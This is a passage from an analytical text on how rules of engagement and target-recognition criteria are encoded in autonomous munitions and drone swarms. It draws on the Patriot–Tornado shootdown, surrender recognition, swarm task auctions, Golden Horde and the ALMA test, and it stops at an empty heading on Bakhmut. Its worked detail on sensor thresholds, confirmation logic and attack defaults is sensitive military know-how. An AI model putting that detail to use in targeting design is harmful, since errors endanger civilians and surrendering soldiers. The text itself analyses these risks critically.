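Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked on this trade-off in the early 2000s for wide-area search munitions, expendable aircraft that search an area and attack what they recognise. Each munition is lost when it attacks, so a wrong attack also ends its search. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, defines a false target as anything that could fool the recognition software, for example because it has a similar size and shape. The rate of attacks on false targets per square kilometre is

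$$\alpha = \eta \cdot f$$

where $\eta$ is the number of false targets per square kilometre and $f$ is the chance that the software mistakes one for a target.

The rate therefore depends on the place as well as the sensor. Jacques notes that it will be much lower for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway junction. Suppose the real target is somewhere in an area of 50 square kilometres and $f$ is 2 per cent. With one false target for every two square kilometres, his formula gives a 79 per cent chance that the munition reaches the target before attacking something else. With five per square kilometre, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Jacques reports that earlier analyses found this rate to be the most important factor in whether such munitions succeed.

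Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, choose the threshold that maximises the probability that a munition attacks a real target while keeping the probability of attacking a false one below a cap "set by the designer or mission planner". Lowering the threshold makes the software recognise more real targets but also accept more false ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve relates these two rates, and the planner selects an operating point on it.

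In one example, there is a single target, and the munition would pass 25 false targets on average if it completed its search.

| | No cap | Cap of 20% on attacking a false target |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recognising the target on meeting it | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Chance that the mission ends in an attack on the target | 53.5% | 48.3% |
| Chance that it ends in an attack on a false target | 31.8% | 20% |

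The cap seems a good trade, since it prevents nearly 12 percentage points of false attacks and gives up about 5 points of correct ones. It is still very permissive by the standard of positive identification, because about 29 per cent of the attacks made under it would hit a false target. The formulas also show how a planner who sets this cap is weighing errors. At 20 per cent, allowing one more percentage point of false attacks would gain almost exactly one more point of correct attacks, so the planner is treating a wrong attack as about as bad as a correct one is good. Requiring 90 per cent confidence treats a wrong attack as nine times as bad as a correct one is good. No threshold in this example could meet that requirement, because real targets are so rare that even at the strictest settings the sensor's reports would be right only about 80 per cent of the time. A munition under such an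 order should therefore not attack at all.

Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a cap, the best schedule lowers it steadily until, near the end, the munition attacks anything it meets. This "go for broke" tactic, as they call it, follows from a utility function that assigns no value to an unused munition and no penalty to a wrong attack. With a tighter cap, the schedule flattens, and in this example varying the threshold raised the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4 per cent compared with keeping it constant.

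A varying threshold helped much more when planners knew roughly where the target was and the munition spiralled outwards from the most likely point. Under a cap of 20 per cent, a constant threshold had to be so strict that the chance of attacking the target fell to 5.7 per cent, because the munition kept searching far beyond the target's likely position. It did much better if it stopped looking for targets beyond a certain radius. Limiting where a weapon may attack can therefore reduce its chance of attacking the target less than requiring more certainty everywhere.

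Before launch, a planner can examine the whole trade-off. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) plots the best achievable chance of attacking the target against each permitted chance of attacking a false one. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) gives decision-makers similar curves. Someone picks a point on the curve, and the software converts it into a threshold, or a schedule of thresholds, that the munition applies during flight to whatever it finds. If there are more false targets than intelligence predicted, the chance of attacking one will exceed the permitted level even if the software works correctly.

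A curve like this is a better basis for a commander's choice than a score of 0.9, because both axes describe outcomes. However, it counts an attack on a decoy, a burnt-out tractor or a school bus equally as one false attack, though Jacques suggests listing civilian vehicles separately to estimate the harm to them. The cap also applies to each munition, so 20 munitions with a cap of 20 per cent could make four false attacks on average. Jacques expects munitions that fly the same path in the same direction to misjudge the same objects. These shared errors would also weaken any rule that a second drone must confirm a target before an attack.

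### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which gives an account of the Royal Air Force inquiry, shows how an engagement criterion can fail even when the people applying it follow their orders.

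Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from the identification system that friendly aircraft carry. Its designers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad. The Tornado met them when it began its descent towards its base. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the aircraft electronically, received no reply, and had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal gives the range as 25 kilometres. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

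The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria reduce the chance of missing an unusual missile, but they put friendly aircraft at risk, and many were flying over Kuwait. A US Defense Science Board task force later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the campaign, enough to make even a very unlikely error a serious danger. If the identification equipment had failed on one flight in a thousand, about 41 flights would have given no reply.

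The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power loss that gave no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, which the battery could not check because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry thought that the crew may not have received the codes because of this isolation, and that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft.

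Training made the criteria more dangerous because it taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and its exercises concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. As the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament, no single cause was to blame. The approach procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the instructions for aircraft without working identification were misleading.

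A swarm without a link would be in a similar position to the isolated battery, applying criteria set in advance without information that others have. Its designers can avoid one of the errors by never treating silence as proof of hostility. Missing information should leave an object unidentified, and the drone should look again if it has time.

### Hostile intent, surrender and wounds

The examples so far involve identifying an object. Some engagement criteria depend instead on what a person intends or is still able to do, which a better camera may not reveal.

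Under American rules, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members simply for belonging to it, unless they are surrendering or are out of action through wounds or sickness. Troops may attack anyone else only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, bases the judgement of imminence on "all facts and circumstances" known at the time, and adds that imminent need not mean immediate. A list of scored features cannot reproduce that test, because its designers may have left out facts that matter.

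Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who might be planting a bomb. Software could recognise digging with 99 per cent accuracy and still be unable to tell whether the hole is for a bomb or a drainpipe. Soldiers at checkpoints use signs, barriers, lasers and warning shots to provoke a reaction that gives clues about a driver's intent. A drone could also give a warning, but if attackers are rare, most drivers who ignore it could still be harmless. If one driver in 1,000 is an attacker, and 90 per cent of attackers but only 1 per cent of other drivers ignore the warning, about 8 per cent of the drivers who ignore it are attackers.

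A commander can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the swarm no authority to act on hostile intent. Soldiers need that authority to protect themselves and others, but a drone has no crew to protect. The commander can't remove the need to recognise surrender and wounds, because both can make it unlawful to attack an otherwise lawful target. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises their condition or should have recognised it.

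If killing a person who has surrendered is judged nine times as bad as a correct attack is good, the drone should hold its fire once the chance of surrender exceeds 10 per cent. A classifier that reports surrender only when it is the most likely explanation would let the drone attack at probabilities well above that. The risk also varies with the state of the battle. Suppose the software misses 1 surrender in 10. If 1 in 100 intended targets is surrendering, the swarm wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of them. If a unit collapses and 1 in 5 are surrendering, it wrongly attacks 1 in 50.

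Wounded soldiers may be harder to recognise because they give no signal. A soldier lying still may be unconscious, hiding or aiming a rifle, and these can look much the same from above.

Evidence from Ukraine shows that soldiers can surrender to machines when people are watching. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. The soldiers held up a sign offering to surrender as a robot approached their dugout, and drones led them to Ukrainian lines. The brigade's operators could read the sign and call off the attack. A swarm that has lost its link would have to recognise the surrender and call off the attack by itself, and there is much less public evidence that software can do this reliably. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the software misses fewer than 1 surrender in 100 would take about 300 representative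 examples without a miss. Those examples would have to include smoke, darkness, improvised flags, and people too badly hurt to raise their arms.

An agreed signal would make surrender easier to recognise. Ukraine has published instructions for surrendering to a drone since 2022, and a designer could train software to recognise the gestures in them. But the law does not require soldiers to know the enemy's preferred gesture. Enemy soldiers might also use the signal to send the drones away and then resume fighting, since a flying drone cannot take prisoners. A commander who worries about this may want a stricter test for surrender, which would increase the risk of attacking soldiers who are genuinely surrendering.

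### Confining the mission

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a swarm doesn't need to solve these problems if its mission rarely raises them. A commander could restrict it to attacking radars, missile launchers and warships in places with few civilians. These objects are military by nature, and a drone can recognise many of them by their shape or radar emissions. Corn's approach would also require less evidence for them in a conventional battle. A Scud launcher in the desert is easier to identify because few other vehicles there resemble it.

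This is the strongest case for encoded engagement criteria, and it works best for uncrewed equipment. Most launchers and trucks have crews, who can surrender or be wounded. The swarm's own plan may make a drone more likely to encounter such a crew. In the running example, with values of 10, 9 and 1, the swarm sends two drones to the launcher. If they arrive one after the other, there is a 60 per cent chance that the first has already destroyed it, and the second could then kill wounded crew members for no gain. To avoid this, the second drone would have to check whether the launcher still works, which may be easier than judging the condition of its crew.

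Confinement also depends on the area staying as the planners described it. Refugees may drive across a desert that was empty the day before, and the software could mistake their vehicles for launchers. Permission to attack there should therefore expire, as it should when a no-strike list has not been confirmed recently.

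## Conditional rules of engagement as links between tasks

Many rules of engagement make one action depend on another, such as "attack only if a second drone confirms the target" or "do not strike before the sensor drone arrives". Whitten and colleagues call the rules of engagement the main source of such links between tasks in complex missions. The basic auction cannot handle these links because a drone can win a task even when no drone has taken the other task it requires. Their extension adds a check before each bid and further checks after each exchange of messages.

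### A rule written as two matrices

The extension groups linked tasks into activities. Suppose the commander in the running example orders that a drone may strike the launcher only if another drone is assigned to confirm it. The activity then has two tasks, confirming the launcher and striking it.

A dependency matrix $D$ records how the tasks are linked. The entry in row $q$ and column $u$ is 1 if task $u$ depends on task $q$, 0 if it does not, and −1 if the swarm may do only one of the two. A timing matrix $T$ gives the longest time, in seconds, by which task $q$ may start after task $u$ starts. A negative entry means that $q$ has to start first.

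Suppose a confirmation takes 60 seconds and the commander considers it out of date five minutes after it begins. With confirmation as task 1 and the strike as task 2, the matrices are

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -60 \\ 300 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 means the strike depends on the confirmation. The −60 means the confirmation must start at least 60 seconds before the strike, and the 300 means the strike must start within 300 seconds of the confirmation. If the confirming drone plans to arrive 400 seconds into the mission, the strike must start between 460 and 700 seconds, so only a drone that can arrive in that window can take the strike.

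Entries of 2 or more express alternatives, so a designer could use them to accept either a second drone's camera image or a detected radio signal as confirmation. An entry of −1 prevents the swarm from doing both of two tasks, for example striking a target and sending a drone only to observe it. The task with the higher bid wins, so if the order is to do one or the other, the scores determine which.

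The commander's order required confirmation by another drone, but these matrices don't encode that the drone must be a different one. The algorithm checks only that some drone has taken the confirmation task, so one drone could take both tasks and confirm its own target. The problem did not arise in the missions that Whitten and colleagues simulated, because different types of drone did the two jobs. With identical drones, the designer needs to add a constraint that assigns the two tasks to different drones.

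### Waiting for a partner or claiming the task first

Before scoring a task, a drone counts the tasks on which it depends, $N_{\text{req}}$, and how many of those have a winner according to the drone's own records, $n_{\text{sat}}$. Under pessimistic bidding, it may bid only if

$$n_{\text{sat}} = N_{\text{req}}$$

For the strike on the launcher, $N_{\text{req}}$ is 1, so no drone can bid on the strike until it has received a message that a drone has taken the confirmation task.

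Someone must also assign a value to the confirmation task, because confirming a launcher does not destroy it and drones do not bid on tasks with zero value. Suppose the target values are 10, 9 and 1, and the confirming drone must stay near the launcher and cannot attack. The best plan sends two drones to the radar, one to confirm the launcher and one to strike it, for a gain of 13.8. The value assigned to confirmation determines whether the auction produces this plan. If the drones assign one task at a time, highest bid first, and keep the tasks they win, the results are as follows.

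| Value of confirming the launcher | What the four drones do | Expected value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Three attack the radar, one the truck | 9.96 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.96 | Three attack the radar, one confirms the launcher | 9.36 |
| Above 0.96 | Two attack the radar, one confirms the launcher, one strikes it | 13.8 |

In the middle row, a drone confirms the launcher when no drone is left to strike it. The commander's order gave no value for confirmation, but that value determines whether the launcher's crew is attacked. For tasks that two drones must do together, Whitten and colleagues suggest splitting the joint value equally. Half of the launcher's value of 5.4 is 2.7, which is enough to produce the best plan here.

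Pessimistic bidding fails when two tasks depend on each other, because neither can be claimed first. This would happen if the designer also decided that confirming the launcher is pointless unless a drone will strike it, and changed the 0 in the bottom row of $D$ to 1. The algorithm then switches to optimistic bidding, which lets a drone claim the strike before any drone has claimed the confirmation. If the timeout is five rounds and no partner appears in that time, the drone releases the strike, along with every task it added later, and uses up one of its limited attempts. When it has no attempts left, it may bid only if the condition appears to be met.

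The designer must choose the timeout and the number of attempts. Drones give up on joint tasks that others would soon have joined if the timeout is too short, and the swarm takes longer to settle on a plan if it is too long. Under a simple rule to confirm before striking, the strike depends on the confirmation but not the reverse, so the algorithm always treats the rule pessimistically.

Whitten and colleagues compared their extension with the basic auction in a simulated 10 by 10 kilometre area. The swarm had three strike drones, five sensor drones that could guide a strike, and eight drones that could only take pictures. Half of the activities were attacks on targets already confirmed as hostile, and the other half were visits to unidentified objects. In each attack, a strike drone and a sensor drone had to arrive within 20 seconds of each other. Another drone could assess the damage, starting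 at least 60 seconds after the strike ended.

With more than about ten activities, the basic auction's score stopped rising, while the extension's kept rising. Both methods assigned about the same number of tasks, but a growing share of the basic auction's tasks had unmet conditions, so the drones could not have carried them out. All of the extension's tasks met their conditions. Whitten and colleagues report in their manuscript that the largest case, with 75 tasks, took less than 40 seconds on one processor. The extension needed more messages as the number of activities grew, while the basic auction needed roughly the same number throughout. The extra messages, most of which came from optimistic bidding, are a disadvantage for a swarm under jamming.

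### Conditions that only appear to be met

The simulated results describe plans, and a plan can go wrong after the drones agree on it. Suppose drone 2 has taken the confirmation task and drone 3 the strike task. The communication link between them fails, and drone 2 crashes before it reaches the launcher. Under the algorithm, drone 3 must give up the strike task if it learns that no drone holds the confirmation task any more, but it cannot learn this unless another drone relays the news. Otherwise, its record still lists drone 2 as the winner of the confirmation task, so $n_{\text{sat}}$ still equals $N_{\text{req}}$ and drone 3 attacks.

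A delay can cause the same error. If a headwind delays drone 2 until 500 seconds, drone 3 may strike at 460 seconds, before anyone has looked at the target. The timing limits use planned arrival times, and drone 3 has only the old plan.

Even with a perfect link, the rule would not work as the commander intended, because the test establishes only that a drone has taken the confirmation task, not whether it has looked or what it saw. If drone 2 arrives and sees a fuel tanker instead of a launcher, the matrix has no entry for that result. This is reasonable for planning, which is the use Whitten and colleagues had in mind. To enforce the commander's rule, the software needs another check just before the strike, such as a recent message from drone 2 that identifies the object as a launcher.

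Requiring a message can stop a drone from attacking a confirmed target. Suppose drone 2 has a 20 per cent chance of being lost before it looks, the link independently has a 50 per cent chance of failing before either drone can report, and the object is a launcher. If drone 3 relies on its record, it attacks without confirmation in 10 per cent of missions. If it must receive a message first, it never attacks without confirmation, but in 40 per cent of missions it holds its fire even though drone 2 has confirmed the target. An enemy with a jammer can raise the second figure.

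The wording of a rule can decide which of these errors occurs. "Attack only if another drone confirms" and "attack unless another drone objects" give the same result as long as the other drone always reports what it sees, so a staff officer could easily treat them as equivalent. When the link fails, however, no report arrives, so the first wording prevents the attack and the second allows it.

### When rules conflict

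As designers add conditions, two rules may conflict, or no option may satisfy all the rules. Researchers proposed several ways to handle these problems in the 2000s and 2010s.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used for self-driving cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, for example by counting the seconds a car spends above the speed limit. A rulebook ranks these rules. If the ranking is complete, the software compares the options on the top rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

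A rulebook for the swarm might rank "metres inside the clinic's closed zone" first, "missing confirmations" second and "target value left standing" third. A drone would then turn back rather than strike an unconfirmed launcher, whatever the launcher was worth. This works only because the drone has the option to turn back. Rulebooks have "no concept of infeasibility", so the software always picks the least bad option, even if every option breaks the top rule. A car that can no longer stop needs to choose this way, but an armed drone should always have the option to hold its fire.

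A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. In one of the paper's examples, an obstacle partly blocks the road. The car squeezes past it if staying in the lane ranks above keeping a safe distance, and crosses the line if the ranking is reversed. Ideally, Censi and colleagues write, national regulations would set such priorities after public debate, and developers would settle whatever remains open. A commander who orders both "confirm before attacking" and "protect our troops from the launcher" without ranking them similarly leaves the priority open, and a developer may end up setting it.

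In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented an ethical governor, a program that checks every attack before the weapon can fire. It applies forbidding constraints, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obligating constraints, which come from the rules for the particular mission. An attack may go ahead only if it breaks no forbidding constraint and at least one obligating constraint requires it.

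In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The mission's rules obliged the drone to attack convoys, so the software searched for a place where it could drop the bomb and spare both buildings. It found one, although the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi. A table of values invented for the demonstration set how much collateral damage each level of military necessity could justify.

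The governor relies on the software to identify targets and their surroundings accurately. Its rule about cultural property, like a no-strike list, cannot protect a cemetery that is missing from the map. It would be safer to require the drone to establish that no protected site is nearby, provided it does not treat unmapped areas as empty.

Rules can also conflict because they come from different countries. In *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, Cullen, Karafili and colleagues wrote machine-readable rules for an unarmed coalition swarm that monitors floods. In their example, an aircraft crashes, and the lead drone sends two others through no-fly zones to search for the crew. One nation lets its drones enter them when people are in danger, but the other requires permission from its base. Both exceptions contradict a general ban on entry, and the researchers resolve this by giving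 the more specific rule priority.

If the second nation's drone has lost contact with its base, it has to stay out. The lead drone may not account for this, because sharing such rules between allies can be a security risk, as Cullen and colleagues note. An armed coalition swarm could have the same difficulty if one country's drones needed a confirmation that another country's drones were not allowed to provide.

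### Tests and software that changes the rules

Later work keeps machine-readable rules and adds more ways to check them. *Policy Cards* (2025) includes rules for a coalition drone-planning assistant that forbid autonomous attacks and refer every choice of target to a higher authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes running rules of engagement and the commander's intent as legal clauses in software. For some kinds of attack, a separate software check for each designated officer would have to allow the use of force. This protects against a single faulty or hacked component, but each added check is one more that a jammed drone may be unable to reach.

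DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to measure how well autonomous weapons follow such rules. Its ASIMOV programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out, including whether it follows the commander's intent. DARPA awarded seven contracts and stressed that the programme builds neither weapons nor algorithms for them (DARPA, 2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The work was to take 24 months in two phases, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

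Kitware, one of the contractors, has since published a benchmark with several partners, including the simulation company Duality, which had announced that it was working with Kitware's team on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025). *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark generates thousands of variations of a mission and rates the difficulty of each test from 0 to 100, based on factors such as fog, rain and altitude. The readiness score reflects the difficulty of the tests that the drone passes, and a separate confidence figure gives the share it passes.

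The readiness score and the confidence figure can move in opposite directions. In the paper's worked example, a drone passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and scores 30, the lowest of these. In the next run it fails the easiest test. Failed tests do not count towards the score, so it rises to 50, but confidence falls from 100 to 66 per cent. A military buyer who compared only readiness scores could prefer a drone because it had failed an easy test. The user can also edit the table that defines difficulty, so the benchmark depends on human choices, much as the rules do.

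In other recent work, software changes which engagement rules apply to a drone during a mission by changing the drone's role. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) simulates four drones defending an area against up to four attackers. Every three or five seconds, a large language model assigns each defender one of four roles: defend, scout, capture or neutralise. A drone in the capture role must keep its distance from the target and needs a second drone to help surround it. The neutralise role removes the distance rule, so a single drone can ram the target, but that drone is lost.

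With the same roles to choose from, Llama 3.3 70B mainly chose ramming, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 tended to choose capture. Choosing the language model is therefore part of choosing the rules. In a second experiment, some of the contacts were harmless civilian drones, which the models had to recognise from pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a defender after a civilian drone 134 times in 80 games, and the two other models tested also made this mistake. All these models were smaller or older than the best available in 2026, so stronger ones may make fewer errors. Like Autenrieb and Ostermann's interceptor design, this design relies on a central planner.

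*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps written rules outside the language model. For each command, the software retrieves the three rules with the most similar wording. The model proposes an action using those rules, and the same model, with different instructions, then checks the proposal. One sample rule requires at least two sensors to verify a vehicle before any engagement. In simulations of a guarded checkpoint, the system detected commands that broke the rules. But an applicable rule worded differently from the command could rank below the top three, and the model might then plan the action without it.

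### When nothing permitted remains

A drone cannot stay in the air for ever, so it needs a default action for when the rules exclude every attack. This default can matter as much as the conditions themselves. If an attack needs three independent confirmations, and each has an 80 per cent chance of getting through, all three arrive 51 per cent of the time. The drone would follow its default on almost half of its missions.

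The default also affects which targets the drones attack while they still have permitted targets. Suppose a missing confirmation rules out the launcher for all four drones. The third drone at the radar would then add 0.96 points and the one at the truck 0.6. If the drones can fly home and the commander values each recovered drone at 1 point, both of these drones turn back. If the designer left out a way to return, an unused drone is worth nothing, so both attack and the truck's driver is in danger.

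Each default has risks. A drone that holds its position may receive a late confirmation, but its battery will eventually run out, and it may come down with a live warhead wherever it is. A drone that returns must reserve power for the trip, which shortens its search, and the enemy may follow it to the launch site. It also brings a live warhead back to the troops who recover it.

A designer can instead send the drone to a preset impact point, as happened in one US flight test. If that point is empty ground, the drone disposes of its warhead there, but someone may have entered the area since planners last checked it. If the point is an enemy position, the default is itself an attack, and the swarm carries it out after failing to meet the conditions for any other attack. The same no-strike list, collateral limit and engagement criteria should therefore apply to it, and the drone needs another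 default in case they forbid it.

Whether a default is safe depends on the mission its designer has in mind. When a language model in Acharya and colleagues' simulation repeatedly returned an unusable answer, the software fell back on a "fixed safe default", which was to defend for the defending team and to attack for the attacking team. One model, Qwen3-30B, triggered the fallback so often that the researchers left it out of their results. A weapon with the same fault would spend much of its mission following a rule its designers meant for rare failures.

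## Weapons tested with target rules loaded before launch

Weapons flew with target rules on board before drone swarms existed. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar emissions and attacks their source, even if nobody knew about that radar at launch, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua. Harpy attacks only one kind of target, so it doesn't need a ranking, but several newer weapons have had to choose between targets.

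### Golden Horde

The best-documented tests come from Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme that linked small glide bombs by radio so that, like drones in a swarm, they could exchange messages to divide up targets after release. A glide bomb has no engine, so once released it cannot wait or turn back and must come down somewhere.

Before the first flight, the programme's manager, Norma Taylor, told Defense News that mission planners would load the bombs with an engagement zone and the known targets inside it. If planners expected other targets there, they would add priorities, and a bomb that found a more important target in the zone would be allowed to switch to it. The zone is a hard constraint, and the priorities serve as a target priority list. The Air Force calls all these instructions together "rules of engagement", a broader use of the term than usual.

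The bombs also carry a playbook of fixed group behaviours, called plays. The software switches a play on or off when certain conditions are met, such as the discovery of a new threat or the loss of some of the bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2021) compares this to American football, where a team may drop the play its coaches called if the other side seems ready for it. The bombs cannot invent plays, but they can start or stop one without needing anyone on the ground to check whether its conditions have been met.

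On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, they made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The rules a mission planner had loaded did not rank the jammer highest, so the bombs picked the two targets with the highest priority. They hit neither target because a wrong software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, and both bombs fell on a fail-safe location. The ranking had worked, but anyone who had reviewed only the priorities before the flight would have missed the fail-safe instruction that determined where the bombs landed.

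A plain ranking is enough when two bombs take one target each, but it cannot determine how many bombs should divert in a scenario that Defense News describes. Four bombs are flying towards one target when one of them detects a more important target nearby. Two bombs divert and two continue. If each bomb has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, as in the running example, the split depends on the ratio between the two targets' values. Two bombs divert if the new target is worth up to 2.5 times as much as the old one, three if it is worth between 2.5 and 15.6 times as much, and all four above that. A planner could instead write the number two directly into a play. The laboratory has not said which method it used.

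After fixing the fault, the Air Force Research Laboratory dropped four bombs on 19 February 2021. Its *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* reports that the bombs found a target that appeared during the flight, assigned themselves to several targets and timed their strikes to coincide.

The last test, on 25 May 2021, used six bombs from two aircraft. A ground station joined the bombs' network and sent them a new high-priority target, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). Two bombs struck a single location together, and two others made a coordinated attack on two targets. Taylor had told Defense News that operators who send such an update must also supply the weapons' priorities and the rules on where they may attack. Without this information,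 the bombs would apply limits planners had written for a different target.

The laboratory calls the bombs semi-autonomous because "they abide by pre-defined Rules of Engagement" and carry out only plays from an approved list. According to its fact sheet, they attack only "targets or specific target groups" that a person selected during planning. If the planner selects a group, such as air-defence radars, a bomb may hit a radar the planner never knew about.

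The three flights involved 12 bombs, and the public evidence comes from the laboratory that ran them. The flights are good evidence that weapons can apply a stored ranking and divide targets among themselves in flight. They are little help in judging how the rules would work among civilians, because the laboratory describes no protected sites or ambiguous objects on the range. The laboratory cancelled planned flights with decoy missiles and moved the programme into simulation.

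### The Swedish demonstration

In January 2026, a single drone in Sweden chose its target with a scoring formula. Amir (2026) reported the test for TechRadar in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. According to Internetua's summary, BAE Systems' ALMA drone detected several objects on a snow-covered range, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission and its parameters, then pressed the start button. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. According to Amir's headline, the drone also relied on a map drawn by people.

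The software came from Scaleout, a company of about 20 people that researchers from Uppsala University founded in 2018, according to Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026). Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the system works. A camera and an onboard computer detect and classify objects, and the software estimates each one's location. A "weighted scoring formula" then ranks them, and the drone flies towards the one with the highest score. The ranking changes as new detections arrive and old ones age, so the drone can switch targets in flight without anyone's approval.

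Scaleout introduces the formula by explaining that objects may differ in type, in how often the drone has seen them and in how confident the software is about them. If all three count towards the score, the formula mixes the commander's priorities with the quality of the view. Suppose, using invented weights, that a launcher gets 9 points for its type and a command vehicle 6, and the software adds 4 points times its confidence and half a point per sighting. A launcher seen once with a confidence of 0.6 scores 11.9. A command vehicle seen eight times with a confidence of 0.9 scores 13.6, so the drone chooses it over the launcher because it had a better view of it. Any formula that adds these terms can reverse a ranking this way.

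Nobody has said whether a soldier, a BAE employee or the engineer who wrote the formula set the real weights. Scaleout calls the criteria "mission-configurable" and says on its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, that the drone selects targets according to "mission requirements". Both phrases suggest that someone adjusts the ranking for each mission, and people set the parameters, according to Internetua's summary.

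The public accounts also differ about the target. Scaleout lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as the types the system looked for, but does not mention an engineering vehicle. The vehicle may have stood in for one of these types, which would be normal in a trial, or the software may have been able to recognise more types than the company listed. If it was a stand-in, the drone scored it as the type it represented, so the test does not show how the formula would rank a real engineering vehicle.

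Scaleout describes a mission with no network connection and no operator in the loop, while Internetua reports that the drone had a continuous link during the exercise. Both accounts can be true if the pilot kept the link only for safety, but then the trial showed that the drone did not need its operator and did not show that it could cope with jamming. According to Internetua, BAE's press release did not mention the strike, so the public knows of it mainly through Scaleout and the press. Scaleout ran the whole system on one drone and regards coordination among several as the next step.

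### Swarms that report to a person

In a 2026 British trial on Salisbury Plain, soldiers programmed a drone swarm to search rather than attack. The trial was part of AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), operators received areas of interest and mission profiles and launched up to six drones at a time. The drones divided each area among themselves, scanned it for possible targets and sent back pictures. The department's account, a news article rather than a test report, mentions no strikes and gives no figures for missed or mistaken targets.

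The teams also retrained the recognition software during the three weeks, as people confirmed or corrected its findings. The partners want to exchange such models quickly in the field. An armed swarm that retrained or swapped models this way could change its engagement criteria without anyone changing the threshold. In the earlier example with 50 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, 71 per cent of the objects labelled as launchers were launchers. If a new model still recognised 95 per cent of launchers but mislabelled 4 per cent of other vehicles instead of 2, that share would fall to 56 per cent. A commander who had approved the threshold for the old model would need to approve it again.

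Ukrainian units use armed drone swarms in combat, running software from the company Swarmer. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a typical mission. An operator marks the area for attack. A reconnaissance drone finds a route to a Russian position, and two drones with explosives follow. Once the swarm has identified a target, the operator authorises the attack, and the drones determine which of them strikes and when. If one drops out, another takes over its task.

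The operator's approval replaces much of the judgement that a disconnected swarm would need encoded as numbers. A person can look at the picture and judge whether the object is a bunker or a barn, and whether anyone is standing beside it. But the drones choose when to strike after the approval, and the longer they wait, the more the scene can change. The Decoder does not report any time limit on an approval.

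Ukrainian sources told The Wall Street Journal that the system had flown more than 100 missions, usually with three to eight drones. That is far more use than any of the trials had, but the sources have an interest in the system's success. Auterion, another software company, kept a person in charge when it tested armed drones at a US military range in Florida in January 2026. One operator directed three drones against three separate targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), which draws on the company's press release.

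### Ten drones near Bakhmut

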